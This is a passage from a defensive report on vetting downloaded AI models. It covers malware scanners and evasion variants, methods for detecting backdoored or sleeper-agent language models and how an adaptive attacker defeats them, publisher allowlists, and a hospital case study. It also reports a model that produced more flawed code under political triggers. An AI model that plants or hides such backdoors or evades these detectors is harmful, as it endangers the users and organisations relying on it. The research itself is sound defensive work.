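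The last column can't show that ModelShield is better than the others, because that set includes only models ModelShield had flagged. Many of these models were also made to test scanners, so the static tools probably did worse on them than they would on ordinary malware.

A scanner's score depends heavily on which models it is tested on. Fickling caught 80% of the Hugging Face models but only 2 of the 84 in the older collection. It handles plain pickle files well but can't read the archives PyTorch stores them in.

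ModelShield caught 47 of the 84 models. Of the 37 it missed, 23 did nothing harmful when they ran (most only printed a message), four were broken, and one contained no attack. That leaves 56 models with a working, harmful payload, of which ModelShield caught 47, or 84%. Five of the remaining nine needed software that wasn't on the test machine, and ModelShield caught them once it was installed. The other four were attacks on Windows, which ModelShield can't detect.

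Most of the evasion variants come from *The Art of Hide and Seek*, a study presented at USENIX Security 2026. No static scanner caught more than 19 of the 29, and none reliably recognised the four that abused TensorFlow operations. ModelShield caught them all because they change how harmful code gets into the file but not what it does when it runs. The test suited ModelShield, though, because Ali and Case gave the pickle variants a payload that read a private key so that there would be suspicious behaviour to observe.

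Ali and Case's check of 10,000 ordinary Hugging Face models better reflects daily use. The static scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight were malicious. Of the three that ModelShield missed, two crashed the loading program before their payload could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing more.

Static scanners and runtime monitors miss different things, so it makes sense to use both. A static scanner can find a payload that runs only on a certain date or input, which a monitor would miss unless the payload ran during the test. Speed is not a serious obstacle. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy can check about 4,850 models a day, so a few machines could probably handle all of Hugging Face's new uploads, except files above ModelShield's 5 GB limit.

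### Testing for a backdoor by running the model

A backdoored model in safetensors format should pass all these scanners, since it contains no harmful code. To find the backdoor, a tester has to examine the model's answers, internal state or weights.

Hasan and Hossain propose a test that needs only the ability to run the model. The tester asks an ordinary question, then feeds each answer back as the next prompt, up to ten times. The text tends to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data. In one conversation that began with "Can you help me?", a backdoored model was generating questions about the user's data by the third step and produced a malicious output at the sixth.

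They used the same six backdoored models and 20 prompts as in their casual testing. The new test exposed five of the models, although only 23 of the 120 conversations (19%) reached a backdoor. Trying several openings helps because one success is enough to expose a model. If each conversation has a probability *p* of exposing the backdoor, the chance that at least one of *n* conversations does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Two of the five models revealed their backdoors in only one of 20 conversations. At that rate, 20 conversations have a 64% chance of catching such a model, so a second run could easily miss it.

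The test raised only two false alarms in 120 conversations with clean models, but both came from the same model, so it wrongly flagged one clean model in six. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both alarms and still caught the same five backdoored models, but Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off by looking at the results.

These backdoors were unusually easy to find because malicious examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and the backdoored models marked each attack with an explicit label that a program could search for. A real backdoor that gives a wrong answer or inserts a small flaw in code has no such label.

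*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, reports a stronger result. Its method looks for traces of poisoned examples that the model has memorised, and it detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms. But the method depends on that memorisation, and another team that tried it on one of their own backdoors found only weak evidence.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

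*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses a clean model for comparison. The clean model doesn't have to be the exact base model, which helps when the publisher hasn't named the base or has named the wrong one.

They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The tester then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how far apart their activations are:

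*s*(*x*) = Σₗ ‖*h*ₗ(*x*) − *r*ₗ(*x*)‖

Here *x* is the prompt, and *h*ₗ and *r*ₗ are the activations of the suspect and the imitation at layer *l*. A high score means the suspect does something with this prompt that the imitation didn't learn.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. One of the groups that stood out was about Harry Potter in general, and another was about obsession with other fictional series. Neither contained the trigger, but together they would give a tester a good idea of what to try next.

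The researchers tried this on eight backdoored models, including four built by other teams. On a scale where 1 means all the relevant groups came first, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. This is the best evidence that any of these methods works on backdoors its developers didn't create. The evidence is weaker for two of the four outside models, because the clean model used for comparison wasn't their ancestor. Any two chat models refuse requests somewhat differently, which can also raise the scores.

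The method produces a ranking for a person to investigate, not a verdict, so it has no false-alarm rate. The method helps less when the trigger is a random string, because it has no related topics that would stand out.

Haselhorst and colleagues argue that an attacker can't hide from the method without damaging the backdoor. But in one version of their own test, which covered only the Harry Potter model, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st place to 31st. A tester who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, and an attacker with thousands of downloads might be satisfied with a backdoor that works about half the time.

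*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also compares activations but needs the exact base model. The best signal appeared on 25% of the inputs with the trigger and on none without it. This was the highest rate possible, because the set-up counted only the top 5% of inputs as positive and 20% contained the trigger. The bigger problem is that Kumar used the known trigger to pick this signal from thousands of others, which a user with a suspicious download couldn't do.

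### Reading the trigger from the weights

Fine-tuning a model to react to a particular word should change how its early layers process that word. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for this change without running the suspect model.

Let Δ*W* be the difference between the suspect's weights and a clean model's in one part of the network, and let *v*ₖ be the internal representation of word *k*, measured on the base model. The size of the change for that word is σₖ = ‖Δ*W v*ₖ‖. This number is not much use alone, because any fine-tuning changes some words more than others. Khilar therefore makes at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base, calculates the average μₖ and standard deviation *s*ₖ for each word, and uses the standardised score:

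*z*ₖ = (σₖ − μₖ) / *s*ₖ

Suppose clean fine-tuning usually gives "the" a score of 8, with a standard deviation of 1, and "ledger" a score of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the suspect scores 8.5 for "the" and 2.9 for "ledger", "the" has the larger change, but its *z* is only 0.5, while the *z* for "ledger" is 9. These numbers are invented, but one of the real triggers was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 possible word pieces.

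The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. After a correction for differences in training settings, it also raised no false alarms on six clean models. A named trigger is useful because the user can test it immediately. In a separate test on six backdoors, deleting the trigger word from users' prompts cut the attack's success rate from 100% to an average of 5%. In another test, further training on clean data left the success rate at 99%.

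The main results come from models with about 360 million parameters, far smaller than most models people download. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated good and bad adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only a little better than chance at 7 billion. An attacker who knows Khilar's formula can also train the model to keep the trigger's score low. When Khilar tested this, the method failed on both backdoors, which still worked every time.

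### Asking a language model to review the changes

In Bulut's method, a language model reads a one-page summary of the changes to the weights and a brief that describes the intended changes. The brief is included because an intended change could look just like an attack. For example, a company might want its coding model to send requests to a new server.

The summary lists the words that fine-tuning affected most. For one backdoored model, it showed that fine-tuning had made the model more likely to end a web address with `invalid` where the base model would write `test`. The reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models and correctly described the redirected requests in all 40. It wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When told in the brief that the redirect was intentional, it flagged only one of the 47.

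The method did much worse on backdoors that Bulut hadn't designed it for. It caught 6 of 15 models that made an extra web request and none of the 12 that changed a single character in an address. Another language model suggested two more kinds of harmful change, and the reviewer caught 2 of 16 models trained with them. A short script that read the same summary did about as well as the reviewer on the main backdoor.

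Bulut also found that a simpler test worked better. It runs the base model and the fine-tune on six ordinary tasks and lists the words that the fine-tune has made much more likely. With that list, the same reviewer caught 46 of the 47 models and wrongly flagged 1 of 160 clean ones. The backdoor evidently shifts word probabilities slightly even on ordinary tasks, although usually too little to change the words that the model writes. An attacker might be able to make this shift smaller, but Bulut didn't test that.

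A brief is also harder to get for a model from a public registry. Bulut assumes the brief is correct, which is reasonable for a company that commissioned the work. On a registry, the closest equivalent is the model card, which the publisher under suspicion wrote.

Language models can also examine weights with their own tools. In a study that Bulut cites, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 inspected much larger models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Astra flagged 73% and Opus flagged 56% of 114 models in which researchers had planted a backdoor by editing a few neurons. Of 103 public models that the researchers hadn't edited, Opus flagged two. Astra flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102, so its low false-alarm count is little evidence of accuracy.

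### What each method needs

| Method | What the user needs | Backdoors found | False alarms | Tried on other people's backdoors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding answers back (Hasan and Hossain) | A way to run the model and recognise a bad answer | 5 of 6 models | 1 of 6 clean models | No |
| Matching activations (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The weights and a related clean model | Better than chance on all 8 models | Gives only a ranking | Yes, 4 of the 8 |
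| Reading the trigger (Khilar) | The weights, the exact base and several clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models | No |
| Reviewing a summary (Bulut) | The weights, the exact base, dozens of clean fine-tunes and a brief | 40 of 47 full fine-tunes, 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 clean models | No |

The two methods that examine the weights need the clean base model. This is easy to get for a fine-tune of a well-known open model, if the publisher has named the right one. The clean fine-tunes are harder to get because the user has to train them. A company that checks many fine-tunes of one base could reuse the same set, but few individuals would train a set to check one download.

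Even the four outside models in the table are research models with known backdoors. Nobody has been able to measure how well these methods work on a backdoor that a criminal trained and hid, because no public example is known.

### Limits in theory

No method can reliably detect every possible backdoor without some assumption about the attacker, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove this in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, where they treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the model is clean or that it has a backdoor.

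The exception makes sense because a tester could then check every input. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts that are ten pieces long, and an attacker can put the trigger in any of them.

Pichler and colleagues point out that detection methods can still work in specific situations, and each of the four above relies on some assumption. Khilar, for example, assumes that the trigger contains a distinctive word, and Haselhorst and colleagues assume that ordinary prompts won't set off the backdoor. A clean result therefore rules out only the kinds of backdoor that fit the method's assumptions.

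Researchers have used cryptography to construct backdoors that no practical test can find, even with full access to the weights. According to Khilar's survey, these constructions cover some simple networks and image models, and they require the attacker to construct the weights directly. Kaneko (2026) argues that a backdoor planted by ordinary training on poisoned data is easier to find, because an investigator can in principle recover anything a model can learn from examples. This is more encouraging for an honest publisher who has used a bad dataset than for a stranger's upload, because the stranger can set the weights to any values.

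### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when bad models are rare. Suppose that one model in 2,560 is malicious, the rate that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face in spring 2026. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 256,000 models:

- 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 95 of them.
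- 255,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 2,559 of them.

That is about 27 false alarms for each true one. If *p* is the share of models that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless models that it flags, the chance that a flagged model is malicious is:

*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here it comes to 3.6%.

At the rate for real attacks, nearer 1 in 82,000, the false alarms are far more numerous.

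| Share of models that are malicious | False alarms per true alarm, if 1% of harmless models are flagged | If 0.1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,560 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 82,000 | 863 | 86 |

The static scanners' results on 10,000 real models fit this pattern, with 557 false alarms and 8 true ones, or about 70 to 1. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models, but that sample is too small to settle the matter. A tool that wrongly flags 1% of harmless models would get the same result about 8% of the time. For trained backdoors, nobody knows what share to put in the first column.

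How much false alarms matter depends on who has to handle them. A person choosing one model can pick another when a scanner flags the first. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a registry with 3,500 new repositories a day would get about 35 false alarms a day. A small team could review that many if they were about code, because a reviewer can open a suspicious pickle and read the command inside. An alarm about weights is much harder to check unless the detector also provides a possible trigger, topic or specific change to test, which is a good reason to prefer methods that do so over those that give only a score.

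A clean result is more informative. In the example, five malicious models and 253,341 harmless ones pass, so the risk that a model is malicious falls from 1 in 2,560 to about 1 in 51,000. That may be low enough for a hobbyist who wants to try a model on a spare machine and knows nothing about the publisher.

But the calculation treats the 95% detection rate as fixed. Attackers can download the public scanners, run them on their own files, and change the files until no scanner flags them. Against such an attacker, the detection rate could be close to zero, and a clean result would be almost no evidence that a file is safe. Getting past an allowlist is harder to practice, because the attacker has to take over an approved account or persuade somebody to approve a new one.

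## How do organisations restrict model sources in practice?

Without restrictions, many developers use models that a scanner has already flagged. Nguyen and colleagues traced the 419 fine-tunes of the 16,977 flagged models and also searched GitHub for the flagged models' names. They found 3,757 of the flagged models, or 22%, in the code of 5,040 projects. The flagged models also appeared in 1,239 demo applications on Hugging Face.

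Some of this code reaches people who never chose a model. The developers of 111 projects also publish software packages, mostly container images, which are bundles of software that companies run on their servers. For example, the Hugging Face plugin for Activepieces, a tool for automating business tasks, refers to the flagged sentiment classifier `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, and the tool's developers publish container images built from that code.

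A scanner flags a model when it finds something that could be dangerous, such as a pickle file with a suspicious function call. Ali and Case's manual check showed that very few flagged models are malicious. The flagged model with the most references, 976 in 350 projects, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. A project's code may also name a model that nobody ever loaded.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked at how some of these projects load flagged models. They identified 554 places where the loading method might trigger the flaw the scanner had reported, and judged that 553 lacked a suitable safeguard. In 272 cases, the developer used a function that the researchers classed as having no safeguard for pickle files. In another 261, the developer left the safeguard out or switched it off. These numbers probably overstate the danger on an up-to-date machine, because recent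 versions of PyTorch restrict pickle files by default.

In some of the recurring code patterns, the code checked a condition before downloading a model, but only to choose which model to use or to see whether the machine already had a copy, not to decide whether to trust the model's source.

The study also found that many machine-learning libraries fetch models through the same few Hugging Face functions. A company can therefore restrict downloads for most of its developers with one control at the point of download, without changing each project's code.

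### Exoscale's list for remote code

Exoscale, a cloud company that runs Hugging Face models for its customers, restricts remote code by publisher. Its *Trusted model providers* lists 19 organisations, including Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia and Qwen, whose models may run their own Python files. If a customer requests remote code for a model from any other publisher, Exoscale rejects the setting with an error message.

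The customer can then open a support ticket with the model's address and a description of the intended use. Exoscale reviews the publisher and considers security, licensing and compatibility before deciding whether to add it to the list.

This rule would have stopped the fake Qwen2 models of September and October from running their mining script, because the accounts behind them aren't on the list. It also inconveniences few customers, since fewer than 2% of Hugging Face repositories contain custom code. But a model that needs no custom code doesn't need an approved publisher, so a stranger's fine-tune with a backdoor in its weights or an altered chat template would pass.

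### Hugging Face's access policy

Hugging Face's Enterprise Plus plan includes a broader control. According to Hugging Face's *Network Security*, a company can block a type of repository, an organisation, a single repository, or a combination such as all the demo applications from one organisation. The company can list exceptions in a field called "Always allowed".

A company can build an allowlist by blocking all models and adding approved publishers as exceptions. If it added `openai`, its staff could download the real Privacy Filter but not the fake one from `Open-OSS`. Blocking only distrusted publishers gives much less protection, because an attacker can open a new account in minutes.

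To set up the policy, the company first lists its network's IP addresses, which Hugging Face verifies by hand. Administrators then require everyone on that network to log in with an account that belongs to the company. Hugging Face checks each repository request from the network against the policy. Administrators can leave the pages of blocked models visible so staff can read the model cards and decide whether to ask for approval.

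The policy presumably doesn't cover an employee who uses a personal account at home. It also has no effect on Ollama or other registries, so a company that wants only approved models has to block those registries separately.

### Cloudsmith's trusted-publisher rule

Some companies put their own server, called a proxy, between their developers and the registry. Developers request models from the proxy, which fetches them from Hugging Face and applies the company's rules. Cloudsmith sells a service of this kind, and Cloudsmith's *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts* provides four sample rules. The service applies them in this order:

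| Order | What the rule looks for | What happens to a matching model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A publisher on the trusted list | Developers can use it immediately, and the remaining rules don't run |
| 1 | Risky file formats, such as pickle | Quarantine |
| 2 | A banned training dataset on the model card | Quarantine |
| 3 | A warning from Hugging Face's scanners | Quarantine |

The first rule lets models from trusted publishers skip the other three rules, but it doesn't block models from other publishers. Those models go through the remaining rules, none of which depends on the publisher. To restrict sources, a company needs another rule that quarantines every model from an unlisted publisher.

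The order of the rules also creates a weakness. If an attacker takes over a trusted publisher's account and uploads a malicious pickle file, the first rule makes the file available before the scan results are considered. It would be safer to apply the scanner rule first and stop there if a model fails. Cloudsmith presents the later checks as redundant for well-known publishers, and skipping them does avoid the work of investigating false alarms, but a trusted name is misleading when the account has been stolen.

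The dataset rule depends on what the publisher wrote on the model card. Cloudsmith's example blocks SmolLM-135M, a small Hugging Face model, because its card names a particular dataset. A model trained on the same data would pass if its publisher left the dataset off the card.

The trusted-publisher rule also doesn't apply to models that staff upload to Cloudsmith themselves, because these lack Hugging Face's publisher information. An employee could bypass the rule by downloading a model at home and uploading it at work.

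### Internal stores and small servers

A company can also block Hugging Face entirely and keep approved models in its own storage. HiddenLayer describes a setup where data scientists request a model through a GitHub form, which starts an automatic scan. If the scan finds no problems, the system copies the model to the internal store. Otherwise, someone reviews the request.

HiddenLayer sells the scanner, and its claim that only safe models get through is too strong, because no scanner can rule out a backdoor in the weights. The workflow also approves models by scan result without considering the publisher. Its main strength is that all requests go through one form, so the company using it has a record of every request and can add a publisher check or a human review.

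Small teams can do something similar without buying a product. In *How to ensure safe usage?*, Sebastian asked on Hugging Face's forum how to stop people on a shared server from accidentally downloading malware. One respondent suggested running a small proxy on the same machine and using the `HF_ENDPOINT` setting to point Hugging Face's download software to it. The proxy would forward most requests to Hugging Face but refuse files with extensions that usually indicate pickle, such as `.bin`, `.pt` and `.pkl`.

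The same proxy could refuse any request for files from a publisher who isn't on an approved list, since the publisher's name is part of the web address. It should probably refuse Python files too. Users could get around it by changing the setting back, but Sebastian wanted to prevent accidents and trusted the people on the server. An administrator who doesn't trust them would also have to block direct connections to Hugging Face.

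### Publisher, repository or revision

An allowlist can approve everything from a publisher, one repository, or one exact revision of a repository.

| What the company approves | Example | What gets in later without a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher | `Qwen` | Every model that the account uploads |
| A repository | `Qwen/Qwen3-8B` | Every new version of that model |
| A revision | `Qwen/Qwen3-8B` at one commit hash | Nothing |

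Approving a publisher takes the least work. Staff can try a new Qwen model on the day it comes out, without asking anyone. But the company is predicting how the publisher will behave and assuming that nobody will steal the publisher's account.

Approving a single repository suits a publisher with one good model and many experiments. It limits the damage from a careless upload elsewhere in the account, but does little against someone who steals access to the account, because they can replace the files in the approved repository.

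A company that approves individual revisions has to make a new decision for every update, but it knows exactly which files it has accepted, because a commit hash always refers to the same files. It can also reasonably accept a model from a publisher it doesn't know, since approving one revision doesn't allow that publisher to send it anything else.

The controls above differ in how precise they can be. Exoscale approves publishers, as does Cloudsmith's sample rule. Hugging Face's policy can approve publishers or repositories, but its documentation describes no rule for approving a single revision. A company that wants to approve individual revisions will probably need an internal store that contains only the approved files.

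These methods also work well together. A company could let its researchers experiment with any model from a list of about 20 publishers on machines that hold no sensitive data, and require an approved revision for any model that serves customers. The strict review would then cover perhaps a dozen models instead of hundreds.

The company's approved list has to cover every publisher in a model's supply chain. An adapter needs one entry for itself and another for its base model. Approving `Qwen` doesn't approve a quantised copy of a Qwen model from another account, so it's often easier for the company to download the original and quantise it in-house.

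### What official guidance recommends

Security agencies recommend trusted sources but don't treat them as sufficient. The most detailed guidance is from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), published jointly with agencies in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies advise organisations to get models from trusted and reputable providers "where possible", which they call simple and effective but not a complete answer. They also advise treating everything from the web as untrusted.

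The two pieces of advice are compatible if a company uses a provider's reputation to choose which models to consider, and its own checks to choose which ones to use. For those checks, the guidance recommends file formats that can't run code, hashes or digital signatures, and tests of the model's behaviour before use and periodically afterwards. It also recommends keeping a registry of specific model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved, and testing each new version. This is stricter than an allowlist of publishers and close to approving each revision individually.

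The guidance leaves organisations to decide which providers to trust, but suggests looking for openness about training data, safety evaluations, bias tests and known limitations. Few models on public registries would meet that standard, because most model cards leave out safety risks. An individual who documents a model carefully might meet it even when a well-known company doesn't.

The agencies revised the text in March 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists performance tests for models and quarantine for outside data among the additions. The quarantine advice is to store new data on isolated systems, test it there, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. This advice is for datasets, but the same procedure makes sense for model files.

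OWASP is a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* says to use models only from verifiable sources, and to check signatures and file hashes because published models come with no strong proof of origin. It also recommends attacking a model in tests that resemble its intended use, since a publisher can train a model to do well on public benchmarks. In one of its scenarios, an attacker fine-tunes an open model to excel at insurance questions and score highly on safety tests, but also to misbehave in response to a few narrow triggers.

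A new edition of the list, OWASP (2026), came out in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), supply-chain risk fell from third place to fourth and now explicitly includes "artifact-trust failure". It fell because another category, which covers AI systems with too much freedom to act, rose from sixth place to third, so the lower rank doesn't mean that the risk has shrunk.

NIST, the US standards agency, has published only drafts on this subject. A January outline (NIST, 2026) lists security controls that organisations might apply to AI systems, including evidence of provenance, checks that components are authentic, separate test environments and measures to stop data from leaving. The outline covers systems that make predictions, such as when a machine will need repair, and NIST plans a separate volume for generative models.

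In October NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The January outline was still the latest text on the project's page. In another draft, from December 2025, NIST urges organisations to extend their supply-chain checks to models and data, according to the National Law Review. A company can use these drafts to structure its own policy, but they don't specify whether to accept a particular publisher.

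### A medical model from an account with one upload

Suppose a hospital wants a model that reads clinic notes and assigns a diagnosis code to each. Its team finds a promising fine-tune of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, published by an account with no other uploads. The weights are in pickle format, and the publisher claims 91% accuracy in the model card but doesn't name the training data. The hospital's allowlist includes Meta but not this account.

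Before spending time on the stranger's model, the team should check whether it needs a medical fine-tune. It can give Meta's official chat model a list of the codes and a few examples, then test it on 300 notes that hospital staff have already coded. If the official model gets 90% right, the team can refuse the fine-tune, because a claimed 91% from an unknown account isn't worth the trouble.

If the official model does badly, the team can look for a medical model from a publisher on the allowlist. The hospital still has to test it on the same 300 notes, because even a good laboratory may have trained its model on textbooks and exam questions, and the model may then handle a doctor's hurried abbreviations badly.

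The hospital could also fine-tune Meta's model itself. Training is fairly cheap, but preparing the data is harder. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers may be able to extract training data from a finished model, or learn whether it included a particular record. So the hospital would have to remove names and other identifying details before training, and control who can use the model. It would also have to check that the finished model still refuses harmful requests.

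In-house training is the best of these options if the hospital has the skills and enough coded notes. A small clinic may have neither. If it still wants the stranger's model, it can admit one revision through the following steps.

During review, the team writes to the publisher to ask what data they used and looks for other evidence of their work. It checks that the files are about the right size, roughly 16 GB for this model, and compares the weights with Meta's to confirm the ancestry. Ancestry matters for medical models too, since Nguyen and colleagues found 32 fine-tunes of `medalpaca-7b`, a medical model on the flagged list. A Llama fine-tune shouldn't need remote code, so the team should reject the model if it can't run without that code.

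To quarantine a model, the team notes the commit hash and downloads that revision to a machine with no patient data, passwords or network access. It scans the files there before opening them.

The team converts the pickle file to safetensors on the same isolated machine, loading it with PyTorch's `weights_only=True` restriction on, and then deletes the original. If PyTorch refuses to load the file, the team should stop rather than switch the restriction off. It also shouldn't use a public conversion service. OWASP cites a demonstration in which researchers used one to insert malware into models.

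The simplest way to handle the template and tokenizer is to discard the publisher's copies and use Meta's. If the publisher trained the model with a different template, the model's answers will get worse. The team then has to read the custom template line by line and account for every difference from Meta's.

The team tests the converted model on the 300 coded notes and on the harmful requests it would use to test any chat model. If it plans to quantise the model, it should test the quantised copy. If none of the 300 notes produces a dangerous error, the team can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 1%, because at a 1% rate the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 500 notes a day, a rate below 1% could still mean up to five dangerous errors daily.

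The team stores the converted files on the hospital's own server and records their hashes next to the original commit hash. The commit hash identifies where the model came from, but conversion creates new files, so the team needs the new hashes to check whether anyone has changed the hospital's copy. All the hospital's software then loads this copy.

The server that runs the model accepts notes from the hospital's records system and returns codes. A firewall stops it from opening any other connection.

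| Step | Risk that it removes or reduces | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Review | An obvious fake, or a false claim about the base model | A dishonest publisher with a convincing story |
| Quarantine | Damage to hospital systems during the checks | Anything that the checks miss |
| Conversion to safetensors | Code hidden in the pickle file | A backdoor, because conversion copies the weights |
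| Template and tokenizer check | Hidden instructions and altered tokens | A backdoor in the weights |
| Testing | Poor accuracy and lost refusals | Rare errors, and triggers that the tests don't include |
| Pinning and an internal copy | Later changes by the publisher or a thief | Faults in the approved version, which now stay until someone replaces it |
| No outbound network | Patient data sent out by the server | Wrong codes, and harmful text that reaches staff |

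The firewall protects the server but not the computers staff use to read the results. If a doctor clicks a link in the model's answer, the doctor's browser opens the connection. Some programs also load images in the answer automatically, and an image address can carry stolen text. Invicti reports that the 2026 OWASP list covers this route.

Every correct answer is a code from a fixed list, so the hospital can close this gap by having the software around the model reject anything else. A backdoor could still pick the wrong code, but it couldn't insert a link or a command. Staff who check a sample of the codes each week would have a reasonable chance of noticing if wrong codes were frequent.

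This makes the stranger's model acceptable for coding notes if the alternatives have failed. It would be a bad choice for recommending drug doses, because a wrong dose can look just like a right one, a filter would catch only the extreme cases, and a single error could kill a patient before anyone reviewed the sample.

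## What does source restriction cost, and when does a trusted publisher fail?

A review like the hospital's takes days of staff time, and the model will nearly always turn out to be harmless. At the rate of real attacks found on Hugging Face, roughly 1 in 82,000, a company could refuse tens of thousands of strangers' models without avoiding a single attack. People who object to source restriction for these reasons are partly right.

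### Weighing refusals against attacks

Hardly anyone uses most of the models that an allowlist refuses, so counting them overstates what users lose. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The roughly 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, and the remaining million or so for 2.4%. Fewer than 3,000 popular models accounted for nearly half of all downloads.

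Someone whose allowlist rules out one copy of a model can often get the same model from another account. In *EvoCache*, Wang and Buyya (2026) examined the 1,000 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. Of the 100 most popular language models in that group, 61 were available from at least two publishers.

A simple calculation shows when refusing a stranger's model is worth it. Let *p* be the chance that the model is malicious, *s* the chance that the attack works on this user's machine, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of refusing, which is mostly the time it takes to find or make a substitute. On average, refusing saves money if:

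*psL* > *c*

The table assumes that half of all attacks work (*s* = 0.5). The losses and refusal costs are invented. The rate of 1 in 7,000 is for the fake Qwen2 campaign of autumn 2026.

| User | Chance that the model is malicious | Loss from a successful attack | Expected loss per model | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with a spare laptop | 1 in 82,000 | $5,000 | $0.03 | $20 |
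| Small company | 1 in 82,000 | $2 million | $12 | $200 |
| Small company during a campaign | 1 in 7,000 | $2 million | $143 | $200 |
| Bank | 1 in 82,000 | $50 million | $305 | $200 |

On these assumptions, malware alone justifies refusing strangers' models only for the bank. At an attack rate of 1 in 82,000, the small company would save money by refusing only if it stood to lose more than about $33 million. The true rate is probably higher, but even a rate ten times as high would raise the company's expected loss only to $122.

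Cheaper measures further weaken the case for an allowlist. If the bank accepts only safetensors files and refuses remote code, *s* might fall to 0.05, which would cut the bank's expected loss to about $30 per model. The bank should therefore adopt those rules before an allowlist.

However, the calculation so far leaves out models that do harm without running any code. Let *q* be the extra chance, compared with an approved publisher's model, that a stranger's model has a serious fault or backdoor that the user's tests miss, and let *H* be the resulting harm. The condition becomes:

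*psL* + *qH* > *c*

If *q* is 1% and *H* is $50,000, the new term adds $500, more than any expected loss in the table. Nobody has measured *q*, so the $500 could be badly wrong. Still, it suggests that a typical company has more to fear from a careless fine-tune than from malware, at least if it uses the model for something important.

Averages also understate the danger for a company that couldn't survive a $2 million loss. Such a company may reasonably pay more than its expected loss to avoid the risk, as people do when they buy insurance.

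### What happens to small publishers

Allowlists favour large companies because their names are familiar and their accounts are easy to identify. This does damage because much of the use of open models depends on other publishers. According to Longpre and colleagues, models published by companies fell from 69.2% of downloads in the years up to 2022 to 37.0% in 2025, while those published by individual users rose from 16.5% to 38.7%. One personal account, Bingsu, had 5.3% of all downloads in the study's long-term ranking, ahead of Facebook with 4.6%.

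People also depend heavily on groups that repackage other publishers' models, for instance by quantising them. Three such groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for 24.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. An allowlist limited to the original laboratories would block all three, and many users would have to convert models themselves.

These shares are only a rough guide to real use because automated downloads inflate the counts, particularly for small models (*The ATOM Report*, 2026). Longpre and colleagues reduced this problem by counting one download per user per day and ignoring models more than a year old.

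Small publishers matter most where large companies offer little. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that more than 75% of the models that list any language list English. Toh and Jain want strict limits on access to the most powerful models, but they still count fine-tuning for underserved languages among the benefits of open weights. Longpre and colleagues found that companies dominate downloads of American, Chinese and British models, while universities, non-profits and volunteers have a larger share of downloads for models from Germany, France and the rest of Europe and Asia. An approved list of large companies will therefore exclude more of those countries' work. If no approved model handles a clinic's language well, the cost of refusing an unapproved one rises from $200 to the cost of training a model.

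A small publisher can get onto an allowlist. Exoscale's list of publishers whose models may run remote code includes Unsloth, which began as two brothers' open-source project for faster fine-tuning and now also publishes quantised copies of other developers' models. Exoscale doesn't say why it approved Unsloth, but its reviews start with a customer's request, which favours publishers with many users.

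That procedure works much less well for a university group with an excellent model in a language few of Exoscale's customers speak. A company can reduce the unfairness by publishing its criteria and letting publishers apply for approval. It can also approve a single revision of a small publisher's model.

### Unwanted behaviour in well-known models

A well-known publisher can also release a model with serious faults. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, whose publisher is on Exoscale's list. The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details, such as who the code was for, to its standing instructions. Without such details, 19% of its answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe flaws rose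 to 27.2%.

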